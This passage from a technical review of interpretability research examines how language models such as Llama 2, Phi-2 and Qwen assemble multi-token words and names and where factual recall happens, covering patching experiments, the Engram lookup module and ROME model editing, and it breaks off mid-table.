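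Kaplan and colleagues used the same technique to study how Llama 2 7B reassembles words. They first tested whether the model distinguishes real words from meaningless sequences of tokens. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They then classified each last-token vector by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% at layer 13. Some of the classifier's mistakes are understandable, such as labelling "Unitarianism" a nonword and "nonwith" a word.

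The classifier might have detected only that certain tokens often occur together. To check, the researchers repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where accuracy reached only 61%. They conclude that the model responds to complete words. However, the second-to-last position has access to fewer of the tokens, so there is less evidence there to distinguish a nonword from a word.

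Next they split single-token words at random into two to five pieces and fed them to the model after 100 tokens of the original text. They compared the vector at the last piece with every entry in the model's input vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time, and 93.2% of the words were the closest entry in at least one layer. They also tested misspelled words. For example, "develpoment" is split into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment", and the vector at "oment" should match "development". Fewer of these words matched, about 40% at the best layer and 66% in at least one layer.

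Words that naturally take several tokens have no vocabulary entry to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector at the X in "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", as if it were an input embedding. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word up to 64% of the time. No layer worked for 22.6% of the words, which the researchers suggest are missing from the model's "inner lexicon".

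Some of these failures may occur because the model doesn't follow the test's prompt, even though the vector represents the word well. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, ran a similar test on four sizes of Qwen 3.5. Larger models generally recovered more, but the four-billion-parameter version fell below the trend. Its developers had trained it to reason before answering, unlike the two smaller versions. For about half of a sample of 40 Gujarati words, it produced reasoning text or invented instructions at some layer instead of repeating the word, which the two-billion-parameter model never did.

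### Evidence that MLPs supply the word

Kaplan and colleagues also compared the output of each MLP layer with the vocabulary. For 70% of the misspelled words, at least one MLP output was closest to the correct word (their introduction gives 85%). This usually happened a few layers before the residual stream matched the word.

They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched "eating", and set them to zero. This affected only about 5% of layers, one or two out of 32, but it cut the share of words that the residual stream matched from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The result is partly built into the method, because the researchers removed the vectors that pointed towards the word and then measured whether the residual stream still pointed there.

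A second experiment avoids this circularity by measuring whether the model answers a question correctly. The researchers split single-token country names in two and asked for the capital. The model was right 88% of the time, 74% after they removed random MLP outputs, and 41% after they removed the ones that matched the country. The MLPs at the end of the name evidently help produce the answer. A stricter control would have removed outputs from the same layers as the matching ones, since some layers may matter more than others regardless of what they output. The experiment also does not settle whether the MLPs look the word up or compose it, because both would produce an output that resembles the whole word.

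The attention weights fit this order of events. Across 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended to the first much more strongly in layers 1 and 2 than a single-token word attended to the token before it. From layer 3 to layer 17, the second token attended to the preceding token less than a single-token word did.

### Recovering the exact spelling of names

Morand and colleagues replaced the prompt to repeat a word, which the model must be able to follow, with a learned one. They fed the model a vector taken from the last token of a name and a "task vector" trained to make the model write out the name. They trained one task vector for each layer, left the model's own weights unchanged, and counted only exact matches as correct. The names came from news text in the CoNLL-2003 dataset, and the models were from the Pythia and Phi families.

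The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and the best vectors came from the middle layers. For comparison, the researchers trained new task vectors to recover random three-token sequences from text, each ending at the end of a word. Phi-2 recovered only 9% of these. The ability is therefore specific to names, or at least to sequences that the model treats as units.

The 65% still overstates how much the model assembles. When Morand and colleagues used only the last token's embedding, before any layer had run, Phi-2 produced 33% of the names. Some of these are single-token names, and others probably end in a token that is enough to identify the whole name. The task vector also pushes the model to produce a name from any input. Given only the embedding of "of", it produced "the United States of America", and given "The", "U.S. News & World Report". The layers raise the success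 rate from 33% to 64%, and that increase is better evidence of assembly than the total.

Many of the failures are close to the right answer:

| Original name | Name that Phi-2 wrote |
|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook |
| Major | John Major |
| IGLS | GLIS |
| Lahd | Hlad |

Yangon and Rangoon are the same city, so an exact match is too strict a test of whether the vector identifies the right entity. Mancini and Mazzone both worked in Italian football, which suggests that the vector encoded the kind of person but not which one. In "GLIS" and "Hlad", the model got most of the letters right but not their order.

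Names that appeared more often in the Pile, Pythia's training data, were easier to recover. Morand and colleagues divided the names by both frequency and number of tokens, and found that frequency mattered more. Long names tend to be rare, and their rarity explains much of the difficulty that seems to come from their length.

When the task vector followed the original text instead of the isolated vector, Phi-2 reproduced 93% of the names, but still only 19% of the random sequences. The model can copy the name from the text, so the vector only has to indicate which words to copy. The researchers conclude that a model does not generally store a name's full spelling at its last token. A single vector has enough room for the spelling, since they could optimise one, starting from random noise, to make the model write almost any name of reasonable length. But there is little need to store the spelling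 in one vector when the model can reread the name.

### Spelling and knowledge in different vectors

The last token's vector may not be the best source for a name's spelling. Morand and colleagues averaged the vectors at all the tokens of a name and found that Phi-2 recovered more names from the average, both with and without the surrounding text. Even averaging the initial embeddings raised exact recovery from 33% to 51%. An average of embeddings contains no information about order, and the model sometimes got the order wrong, as when it turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". The last-token vector from a middle layer did better, at 64%, so it contains more than an unordered collection of tokens.

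Averaged vectors were worse than last-token vectors for recovering facts about the entity, and so were vectors first passed through a linear layer trained to improve spelling. The researchers tested this by fitting a linear map from a landmark's vector to its country's vector, using 50 examples, and having the model write out the resulting country. Last-token vectors gave the exact name 74% of the time. Averaged vectors probably did worse because the earlier tokens carry much of the spelling but little of the knowledge. At "Eiff", the model has not yet read the whole name and has had less chance to retrieve anything about the tower.

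### Why the model succeeds where a linear probe fails

If the vector at "Wars" encodes the film series instead of the individual tokens, a linear probe cannot decode "Star" from it, but the model's later layers can still supply the name. The model also generates one token at a time, so once it has produced "Star", it only has to predict "Wars".

The results from Morand and colleagues support this explanation. Simply reading out the tokens wouldn't easily explain why the model answered "Yangon" for "Rangoon", or why it did better on frequent names. The scrambled letters of "GLIS" suggest that some information about the tokens also survives. Successful decoding therefore doesn't measure how much of the original token information is left.

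The same difference appears with attributes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to extract twelve kinds of fact from GPT-J's vectors for entities, either with a linear classifier or by inserting the vector into a prompt such as "The largest city in x". For a company's chief executive, insertion was right 47.8% of the time and the classifier 5.0%. Insertion was significantly better on six of the twelve tasks, and the classifier on one. The comparison favours insertion, because an insertion counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of target layer, while half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the classifier. But it shows that the model may be able to extract much more from a vector than a classifier's accuracy suggests.

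### Adding assembled words to the vocabulary

If the vector at the last token represents the whole word, a model should be able to take it as a single input and skip the assembly. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding new words to Llama 2's vocabulary. For each word, they took the vector from the earliest layer at which the model could repeat it. Vectors inside the model differ systematically from input embeddings, so they used the existing vocabulary $V$ to find the rotation that best maps one onto the other:

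$$T_\ell = \arg\min_{T^\top T = I} \sum_{t \in V} \lVert T h_\ell(t) - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is its embedding. A second rotation produced the vector the model needs to predict the new word. The researchers then trained two correction matrices on 20 million tokens, without changing the model's original weights.

As an alternative, they gave each new word the average of its pieces' embeddings. The accuracy figures below are the share of all tokens that the model's top next-token prediction got right.

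| Text | Original model | Average of the pieces | Assembled vector | Reduction in tokens with assembled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% | 10.5% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% | 14.5% |

The assembled vectors preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy. These overall figures all fell slightly, although the paper's introduction reports a slight improvement. On the new words in English Wikipedia, accuracy fell more, from 32.2% to 28.4%, even when the researchers counted either the new token or the first piece of the old spelling as correct. They also chose the new words from the test texts, so the reduction in tokens would probably be smaller on other text. In Arabic, the model could repeat only 16% of the candidate words, and the rest stayed in pieces.

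Mehta and colleagues applied the method to 14 languages, where shorter input would be more valuable. Qwen 3's tokenizer needs almost ten times as many tokens for Odia as for the same content in English. They also found that models assemble parts of words along the way. "Layla" reaches the model as "L", "ay" and "la", and it could write "Lay" from the vector at "ay" after the first layer, and "Layla" from the vector at "la" after the fifth. Their own method, FragMend, adds such fragments to the vocabulary as well as whole words. This shortens the text further, but at a cost in reading comprehension:

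| Language | Original accuracy | After adding whole words | After adding fragments too | Time saved in translation with fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.9% | 72.9% | 70.8% | 15.3% |
| Gujarati | 79.6% | 75.0% | 68.9% | 12.5% |
| Odia | 81.9% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 13.3% |
| Burmese | 76.0% | 72.8% | 61.6% | 7.8% |

Adding fragments lowered the model's score in Odia by 19 points compared with the original, although Mehta and colleagues describe the losses as minor. The losses were smaller on simpler tasks, and the Gujarati score for sorting sentences by topic rose slightly, from 82.8 to 83.9. The time savings were modest partly because the models often wrote the old pieces instead of the new tokens. In most languages, they achieved less than half the reduction the new vocabulary allowed.

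Assembled vectors beat the alternatives by about 20 points for several languages in non-Latin scripts, but averaging the pieces worked best for languages in the Latin alphabet. This seems to conflict with the English results from Llama 2, but Mehta and colleagues trained each new embedding directly, which could compensate for a poor starting value. Pieces of words in Latin script may also be more meaningful, whereas a tokenizer can split text in other scripts into single bytes. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also builds each new token's starting embedding from its component tokens, without using vectors from inside the model.

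Both tests of assembled vectors used individual words, as delimited by spaces. Mehta and colleagues leave units that span more than one word, which would include "Space Needle", to future work.

### A lookup table for short token sequences

A more radical approach is to build the lookup into the model before training. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek, does this with a module called Engram. At every position, Engram uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as separate keys to a large table of learned vectors. If each word in "Alexander the Great" is one token, Engram can fetch a vector for the whole phrase in one step at "Great".

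The table cannot have a separate row for every possible sequence, so Engram uses hashing, and unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. It reduces the damage by combining several tables with different hash functions. A gate then decides how much of the retrieved vector $e$ to add to the residual stream $h$:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, W_V e$$

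The function $\sigma$ keeps $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the dimension of $h$. The equation omits a small convolution that Engram also applies. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, the gate can nearly close. Cheng and colleagues show examples in which the gate opens at the end of "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", but they selected the most interpretable of eight gates.

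They compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs ("experts") for each token. The Engram version had fewer experts and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter table.

| Benchmark | Baseline | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
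| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

PopQA barely changed, though it should have improved the most if the table mainly stored facts about named things. The larger gain in reasoning fits the paper's explanation that Engram frees the early layers from assembling common phrases, leaving them more capacity for other work.

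To test this explanation, they compared the vectors at the last tokens of names in the two models. The vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the baseline. In a smaller 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best at layer 2, after one round of attention had given the gate some context. Both results suggest that the lookup replaces early processing. But the similarity measure compares the overall arrangement of the vectors, so it doesn't show directly that names are complete seven layers sooner.

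When Cheng and colleagues switched Engram off in the trained model, performance on TriviaQA fell to 29% of its original level, while reading comprehension stayed at 81% to 93%. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. But recall would also collapse if the table helped to identify the name and the rest of the network supplied the facts, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The model had also never learned to work without the table, as they acknowledge.

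Keys of two or three tokens are too short to identify many names. At the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the table can match at most "Princess of Wales", and attention still has to bring in "Diana". Different names can also end in the same tokens. *EngramEdit* (2026), a method for changing facts in such models, has to allow for this because altering the vector for "of Alex" affects every expression that ends in those words. *TF-Engram* (2026) proposes storing whole phrases such as named entities instead, which would match name boundaries better.

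### Why estimates of depth disagree

Published answers to the question of where detokenization happens range from the first layers to the middle of the network. Differences between models explain part of this, but the estimates vary almost as much within a single model. All of the following come from Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers:

| What the experiment measured | Layers | Source |
|---|---|---|
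| Extra attention from the last token of a word to the previous piece | 1–2 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| First layer at which patching the last token's vector closes 80% of the gap to the target word | 2 for two tokens, 6 for six | Busigin and Pinter |
| Layers from which the model best repeats a multi-token word | 5–7 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Layers over which probes lose the tokens of a name | up to about 10 | Feucht and colleagues |
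| Layer that best separates words from nonwords | 13 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Layer at which an artificially split word best matches its whole-word embedding | 15 | Kaplan and colleagues |

Patching identifies a word at an earlier layer than matching against input embeddings does, but the two results can both be right. Patching only requires the vector to contain enough information for the remaining layers to recover the word. For a match, the vector itself has to resemble the whole word's embedding more than that of any other vocabulary entry. This happens later because the residual stream still contains the embedding of the word's last piece, which interferes with the match until later layers have added enough to outweigh it.

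The result of inserting a vector depends on the layer where it is inserted. Kaplan and colleagues inserted vectors at the input, so a vector from layer 5 passed through the first five layers a second time and could be processed further. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each vector at the layer it came from, which avoids this repetition but leaves traces of the placeholder in the layers below. Morand and colleagues trained a separate task vector for each layer, which can compensate for differences between deep vectors and input embeddings. This may be why their success rate peaked in the middle of the network, while simple repetition in Llama 2 peaked by layer 7.

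Some of the figures are the layer of first success, and others are the layer where performance peaks. A measure can reach a useful level well before its peak. For example, scores on the test for nonwords peaked at layer 13, but most of the increase had occurred by layer 6.

Morand and colleagues also looked for a layer that completes the representation of a name. In Phi-2, they switched off one attention or MLP block at a time and measured how much the last token's vector changed in later layers. Only switching off blocks in the first layer clearly changed it. No single layer after the first seems indispensable, but later layers may still contribute, because other blocks may have compensated for the missing one.

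## Where facts are retrieved once the name is assembled

In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the name comes near the start, but the model predicts the answer at the last token. Information about the Space Needle therefore has to move from the name to that token. Most accounts of how this happens go back to two studies from 2022 and 2023, which examined GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a few related models.

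### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completes correctly, and ran each prompt in three ways. In the clean run, they saved every activation. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the remaining run, they kept the noise but restored one saved vector, at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it wins back:

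$$\mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P(o \mid \text{noise},\ h_i^\ell \text{ restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noise})$$

where $o$ is the correct answer. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 won back 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, but this was unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. The strong effect at the name was new.

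Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer did very little, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. In another test, they restored the whole vector in an early layer but kept the MLP outputs at that position corrupted. This had no effect, whereas restoring the vector in a higher layer worked even without the MLPs. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

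The low figure for attention is weak evidence that attention does little at the name. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, restoring only the attention outputs isn't enough for an MLP that depends on all the name's tokens, because the noise on "le" remains. Early attention at the last subject token was more prominent in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. These models have fewer layers (28 and 44), and Meng and colleagues suggest that they must therefore collect the name within a layer or two.

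Causal tracing also does not reliably identify the best layers to edit when changing a fact. Kowshik and Feucht (2024) summarise this finding from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* in their course notes, *Factual Association*. Editing a layer other than those with the strongest tracing effects can override the same fact.

### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves from the name to the answer by preventing the last position from attending to chosen words. They set the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered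 it by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject.

To find out what the subject's vector contains by then, Geva and colleagues applied the model's output layer to it and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". At the last subject token, close to half of the top 50 matched words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, far more than at other positions. Setting the MLP outputs to zero there for ten early layers cut the share of matches by 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. The researchers therefore attribute subject enrichment mainly to the early MLPs. Their measure is lenient, since it accepts more than 1,000 words per subject, many only loosely related to it. But the first embeddings score far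 lower on the same measure, so the layers must add much of the related information.

The last step is to extract the one attribute that the prompt asks for. At the last position, the output of at least one attention layer ranked the correct token first in 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's answers, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The correct token ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention doesn't merely copy the strongest association. Extraction succeeded up to 50% less often when the researchers gave attention the subject's vectors from early layers, before enrichment.

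Some answers may not require the assembled name. Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights link one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. For example, a head links the "van" in "Philippus van Limborch" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". A model can use this link to guess where Limborch came from without identifying him.

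Usually, though, the last subject token is the important one. When the researchers let GPT-2 XL's last position attend to only one of the subject's tokens, the model normally still made the same prediction if that token was the subject's last, but the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if it was an earlier one.

Later studies have found much the same pattern in other settings. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the attention test in several languages and found that the subject and relation reach the last token in layers 10 to 20 for both English and non-English prompts. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) used questions with several correct answers and also found that MLPs mattered most at the subject in early layers, and attention at the last token in the middle layers.

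*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same early effect at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, in all four models it studies. This is more surprising because these models fill in masked words and normally let every position attend to every other, so "Space" could collect the whole name just as well as "le". The usual explanation, that the last subject token is the first position with access to the complete name, therefore can't be the only one. The pattern might persist because developers sometimes build diffusion models from ordinary left-to-right models.

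The three-step account is still the usual one, with some refinements. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) describes recent work in which several mechanisms at the subject, the relation and the last position each add part of the answer.

### Early MLPs or early attention

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using samples of 100 facts that the models completed correctly. At the last subject token, the most prominent effects came from early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and the Llama models, and from early attention layers in the Qwen models. DeepSeek's smaller models, which are Qwen or Llama models with further training, mostly resembled the models they were built on.

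The researchers then tried to confirm this by removing a component from the path. They restored the vector at the last subject token but kept the attention or MLP output corrupted in the layer where that component's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Early component that stood out in tracing | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without the MLP |
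|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MLP | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Attention | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the MLP matters far more than attention in all four models, including the two based on Qwen. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because other attention layers can carry the same information when one fails. They put more trust in a test similar to Geva's. They set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words associated with the subject. Removing early attention greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models.

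However, the division between families is not clean. Llama 3.2 3B also depended on early attention in this test, although it had resembled the other Llama models in causal tracing. Early attention was also prominent in GPT-2 Large, and the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

Removing attention could cause a large drop in Qwen even if its attention layers don't store facts. If attention brings the pieces of a name together, then without it the MLPs at the end of "Space Needle" have only "le" to work on and can't retrieve anything about the tower. The results in the table fit this explanation, since the MLPs still seem to be necessary in Qwen. The single-entity neurons that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen 2.5 7B were also in early MLP layers.

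It is still unclear why Qwen's attention is more prominent than Llama's. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP sizes, numbers of attention heads, attention types and vocabulary sizes, but none of these separated the two groups. Positional encoding, which separated fast from slow models in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, doesn't explain it either, because Llama and Qwen both use rotary encoding.

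### Subjects that are a single token

If early attention in Qwen only joined the pieces of names, its effect should disappear when the name is one token. Choe and colleagues rewrote prompts from CounterFact to get 100 with single-token subjects, worded so that all the models gave the same answers, and repeated causal tracing on the four models in the table. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the two Qwen-based models than in the GPT models, and early MLPs still dominated in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. Joining pieces therefore can't fully explain the difference between the families.

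But in these prompts, the subject is a single token, and earlier positions cannot attend to it. Any information about the subject that the restored attention output brings back must therefore come from the subject's own position, the only one the noise affects. The attention layer is then acting more like an MLP, transforming the vector of a single token. Restoring its output may only give the later MLPs the name that the noise had hidden, in which case the MLPs could still be retrieving the facts.

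In all four models, restoring the vector at the relation token immediately after the subject had a larger effect with single-token subjects than with multi-token ones. Choe and colleagues suggest that knowledge about a longer name accumulates over its tokens and comes together at the last one. A single-token name has too few positions for this, so the model also uses the next token.

This explanation doesn't follow from the standard account, in which enrichment happens at one position over many layers. A single-token name passes through as many layers as a longer name and needs none of them to join tokens, so if anything it should have more layers left for enrichment. In Google DeepMind's study of athletes, five MLP layers at one position were enough to get from a two-token name to the right sport in most cases.

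The experiment also changed more than the number of tokens, because rewriting a prompt can move the relation closer to the subject. In the invented prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", several words separate the subject from "city", which specifies the kind of place, but in "France borders" the word after the subject expresses the whole relation. This difference could increase the effect at the word after the subject, regardless of how many tokens the subject has. The agreement between the four models doesn't rule this out, because they all processed the same 100 prompts. A set that small could also easily contain an unusual mix of relations.

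Single-token names are also more common in training text, which also complicated the comparisons of short and long names in Morand and colleagues' work. A model might retrieve facts about a familiar name in earlier layers, soon enough for the next position to pick them up and pass them on. Another possibility is that the name's only token doesn't show whether the name is complete. "Paris" might be followed by "Hilton", and the next token settles which name it is. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but either would produce the same shift without a shortage of positions.

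### Subjects at the very start of a prompt

A single-token subject can also be the first token in the prompt, as in "France borders", which is impossible for the last token of a longer name. If many of the single-token subjects came first, the comparison would confound the effect of name length with the effect of position. Choe and colleagues don't report how many did.

Research on model editing shows how much the first position can matter. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a fact by altering the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP. It treats this matrix as a memory that maps a key $k$, computed at the subject's last token, to a value $v$ that leads to the answer. To insert a new value $v_*$, it calculates

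$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W\bar k)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top\, \bar k}$$

where $\bar k$ is the average of the subject's keys after various short random texts, and $C$ is a fixed matrix computed from the keys of ordinary text. A few edits ruined the whole model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of these edits involved a single-token subject at the start of the prompt.

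The immediate cause was an inconsistency in ROME's code, which *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) identified independently. In place of the last $\bar k$ in the denominator, the code used the key of the subject without any text before it. The two keys are normally similar, but when the subject is a single token, the key without preceding text comes from the first position, where it is very different. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal ones, so the collapse-causing edits made enormous changes to the weights. The worst edited model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from about 69 to over 26,000.

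Using the average key throughout prevented the collapse, but most of the edits then failed. GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in only 5% of these cases, compared with over 90% for normal edits. Success rose to 100% when Yang and colleagues put a short random text before each test prompt, which changed only the subject's position. An edit based on the subject's usual vector doesn't work at the first position because the MLP receives a different vector there.

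In the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits, first tokens also have very similar keys. Yang and colleagues measured the mean distance of keys from their average and found 0.58 for first tokens and 13.9 for later ones. The difference appears after layer 8. A middle-layer MLP could therefore hardly distinguish between subjects in the first position, and would have difficulty retrieving facts specific to each. The model would have to retrieve those facts in earlier layers or at a later position, such as the relation token.

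The cause of this convergence is unclear. The first token can attend only to itself, and Yang and colleagues found no such anomaly in the encoder of T5, where tokens can attend in both directions. Position vectors also contribute, but giving the first token the second token's position vector did not fully prevent collapse.

In Qwen, the first token may change even sooner. Language models often direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), these sinks appear at layer 2 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the Qwen model in Choe and colleagues' single-token test, and at layer 5 in the instruction-tuned 14B version. If the subject is the first token, it would have to serve as the sink from then on, which could interfere with enrichment.

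The first position also affected the original knockout results. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking attention to the first token was harmful whatever that token was. When they left it accessible, blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 40% instead of 60%. A single-token subject at the start is itself the first token, so the two effects cannot be separated.

But the first position probably doesn't explain the whole shift towards the relation token. Llama's tokenizer normally adds a start-of-text marker, so the subject doesn't come first. Yang and colleagues found that the edits that ruined GPT-2 XL and GPT-J ruined Llama 2 and Llama 3 only when the researchers removed this marker. Yet in Choe and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 1B showed the same shift as the other models. Unless they ran it without the marker, something else must contribute to the shift. Repeating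 the test with a short text before every prompt would show how much the first position contributes.

### Names that the model can identify early

The last subject token is usually the most important, but there are clear exceptions. Meng and colleagues give two prompts about Microsoft products. For "NTFS", a file system whose name the tokenizer splits into letters, the MLPs at the last letter are decisive. For "Windows Media Player", the MLPs at "Windows" are decisive, and the last word matters little. Likewise, GPT-2 XL's answer about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric depends on "Mitsubishi", and its answer about where Madame de Montesson died depends mainly on "Madame".

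Part of a name is sometimes enough to answer a question about an entity, even if it doesn't identify the entity. For example, "Windows" could start many product names, but Microsoft makes nearly all of them. A model may also identify the entity before the name ends, as in Feucht and colleagues' example of the Eiffel Tower. If it recognises the tower after "The", "E" and "iff", it could start retrieving facts at "iff" and continue at "el" and "Tower". If the tokenizer keeps "Eiffel" whole, retrieval could start at that token, and only "Tower" would remain.

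The model can't identify "Space Needle" early in this way, because the name stays ambiguous until the second word however the tokenizer splits it. The number of positions available for retrieval therefore depends on how many tokens remain once the name becomes recognisable. Two names with the same number of tokens can differ in this respect, and so can two segmentations of the same name.

Part of Choe and colleagues' explanation could still hold if the model recognises a name early, because knowledge can then accumulate over several positions. A four-token name that stays ambiguous until its last token gives the model no more positions for this than a single-token name. If they are right about accumulation, the shift to the relation token should also occur with such four-token names. Feucht and colleagues offer the Eiffel Tower only as a possible case of early recognition and did not measure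 when the model recognises it. Causal tracing at every token of many names, sorted by how predictable the rest of each name is, would test both ideas.

### When the entity reaches the final token

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) measured how long the model keeps depending on the entity's own position. The experiment used 83 pairs of prompts with the same question about two different items, such as the capitals of France and Japan. Other questions included the past tense of a verb and the symbol of a chemical element. Agarwal copied a vector from the Japan prompt into the France prompt, either from "Japan" to "France" or from the final token of one to the final token of the other. The patch counted as successful if the answer changed from "Paris" to "Tokyo".

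In early and middle layers, patching the entity's token succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, while patching the final token succeeded only about 2.4% of the time. In late layers, patching succeeded 2% to 4% of the time at the entity's token and 88% to 97% at the final one, because the answer had by then moved to the end of the prompt.

Agarwal also compared the layers at which the relation and the entity begin to control the answer at the final token. The table gives the layer from which patching the final token changes more than 40% of the answers to match the transferred relation or entity. To transfer the relation, Agarwal used prompts about the same entity. For instance, Agarwal copied the final token's vector from "The official language of France is" into "The capital of France is" and checked whether the answer became "French".

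| Model | Number of layers | Relation controls the answer from | Entity controls the answer from | Entity-token patching gives way to final-token patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | Layer 6 | Layer 18 | Layers 18–20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layers 20–22 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 | Layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 | Layers 24–26 |

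In every model, the relation reached the final token before the entity did, as Geva and colleagues had found with a different method. In the middle layers, the final token's vector seems to encode the question almost independently of the entity. When Agarwal copied this vector from the prompt about Japan's language into the one about France's capital, the answer was "French" in 79% to 86% of cases at the best layer, and "Japanese" in at most 11%. The exact layers are less certain, because Agarwal tested only every other layer and used short, uniform prompts.

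Agarwal describes the wait for the entity as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". The high success rate in the earliest layers doesn't support the claim about knowledge. Because each of these items has a single position in the prompt, replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" at the start of the network is almost the same as changing the word. The patch would succeed even if the model had not yet retrieved any facts about Japan. The late end of the range is more informative because, in Llama 3.2 3B, the answer still depends on the vector at the entity's position until about layer 18, which leaves many layers for enrichment there.

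Patching the early layers would also be informative if the names had several tokens. Suppose one prompt asks which city the Space Needle is in, another asks the same about the Eiffel Tower, and the experimenter copies only the vector at "Tower" into the position of "Needle". At the first layer, the model would receive something like "Space Tower", so the patch should usually fail to change the answer to Paris. It should start working once the vector at "Tower" represents the whole name, and stop working once the answer has moved to the prompt's final token. The layers in between would show how long the name's last token alone determines the answer. For names like "Windows Media Player", the patch might never work, because later layers could take the answer directly from "Windows".

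## What happens to recall when the same name is cut or written differently

Comparing recall for "France" with recall for "Space Needle" changes the entity, its popularity and the relevant facts as well as the number of tokens. A cleaner comparison keeps the entity and the question fixed and changes only the form of the name. There are three ways to do this, and they are easy to confuse:

| Change | Example | What changes with it |
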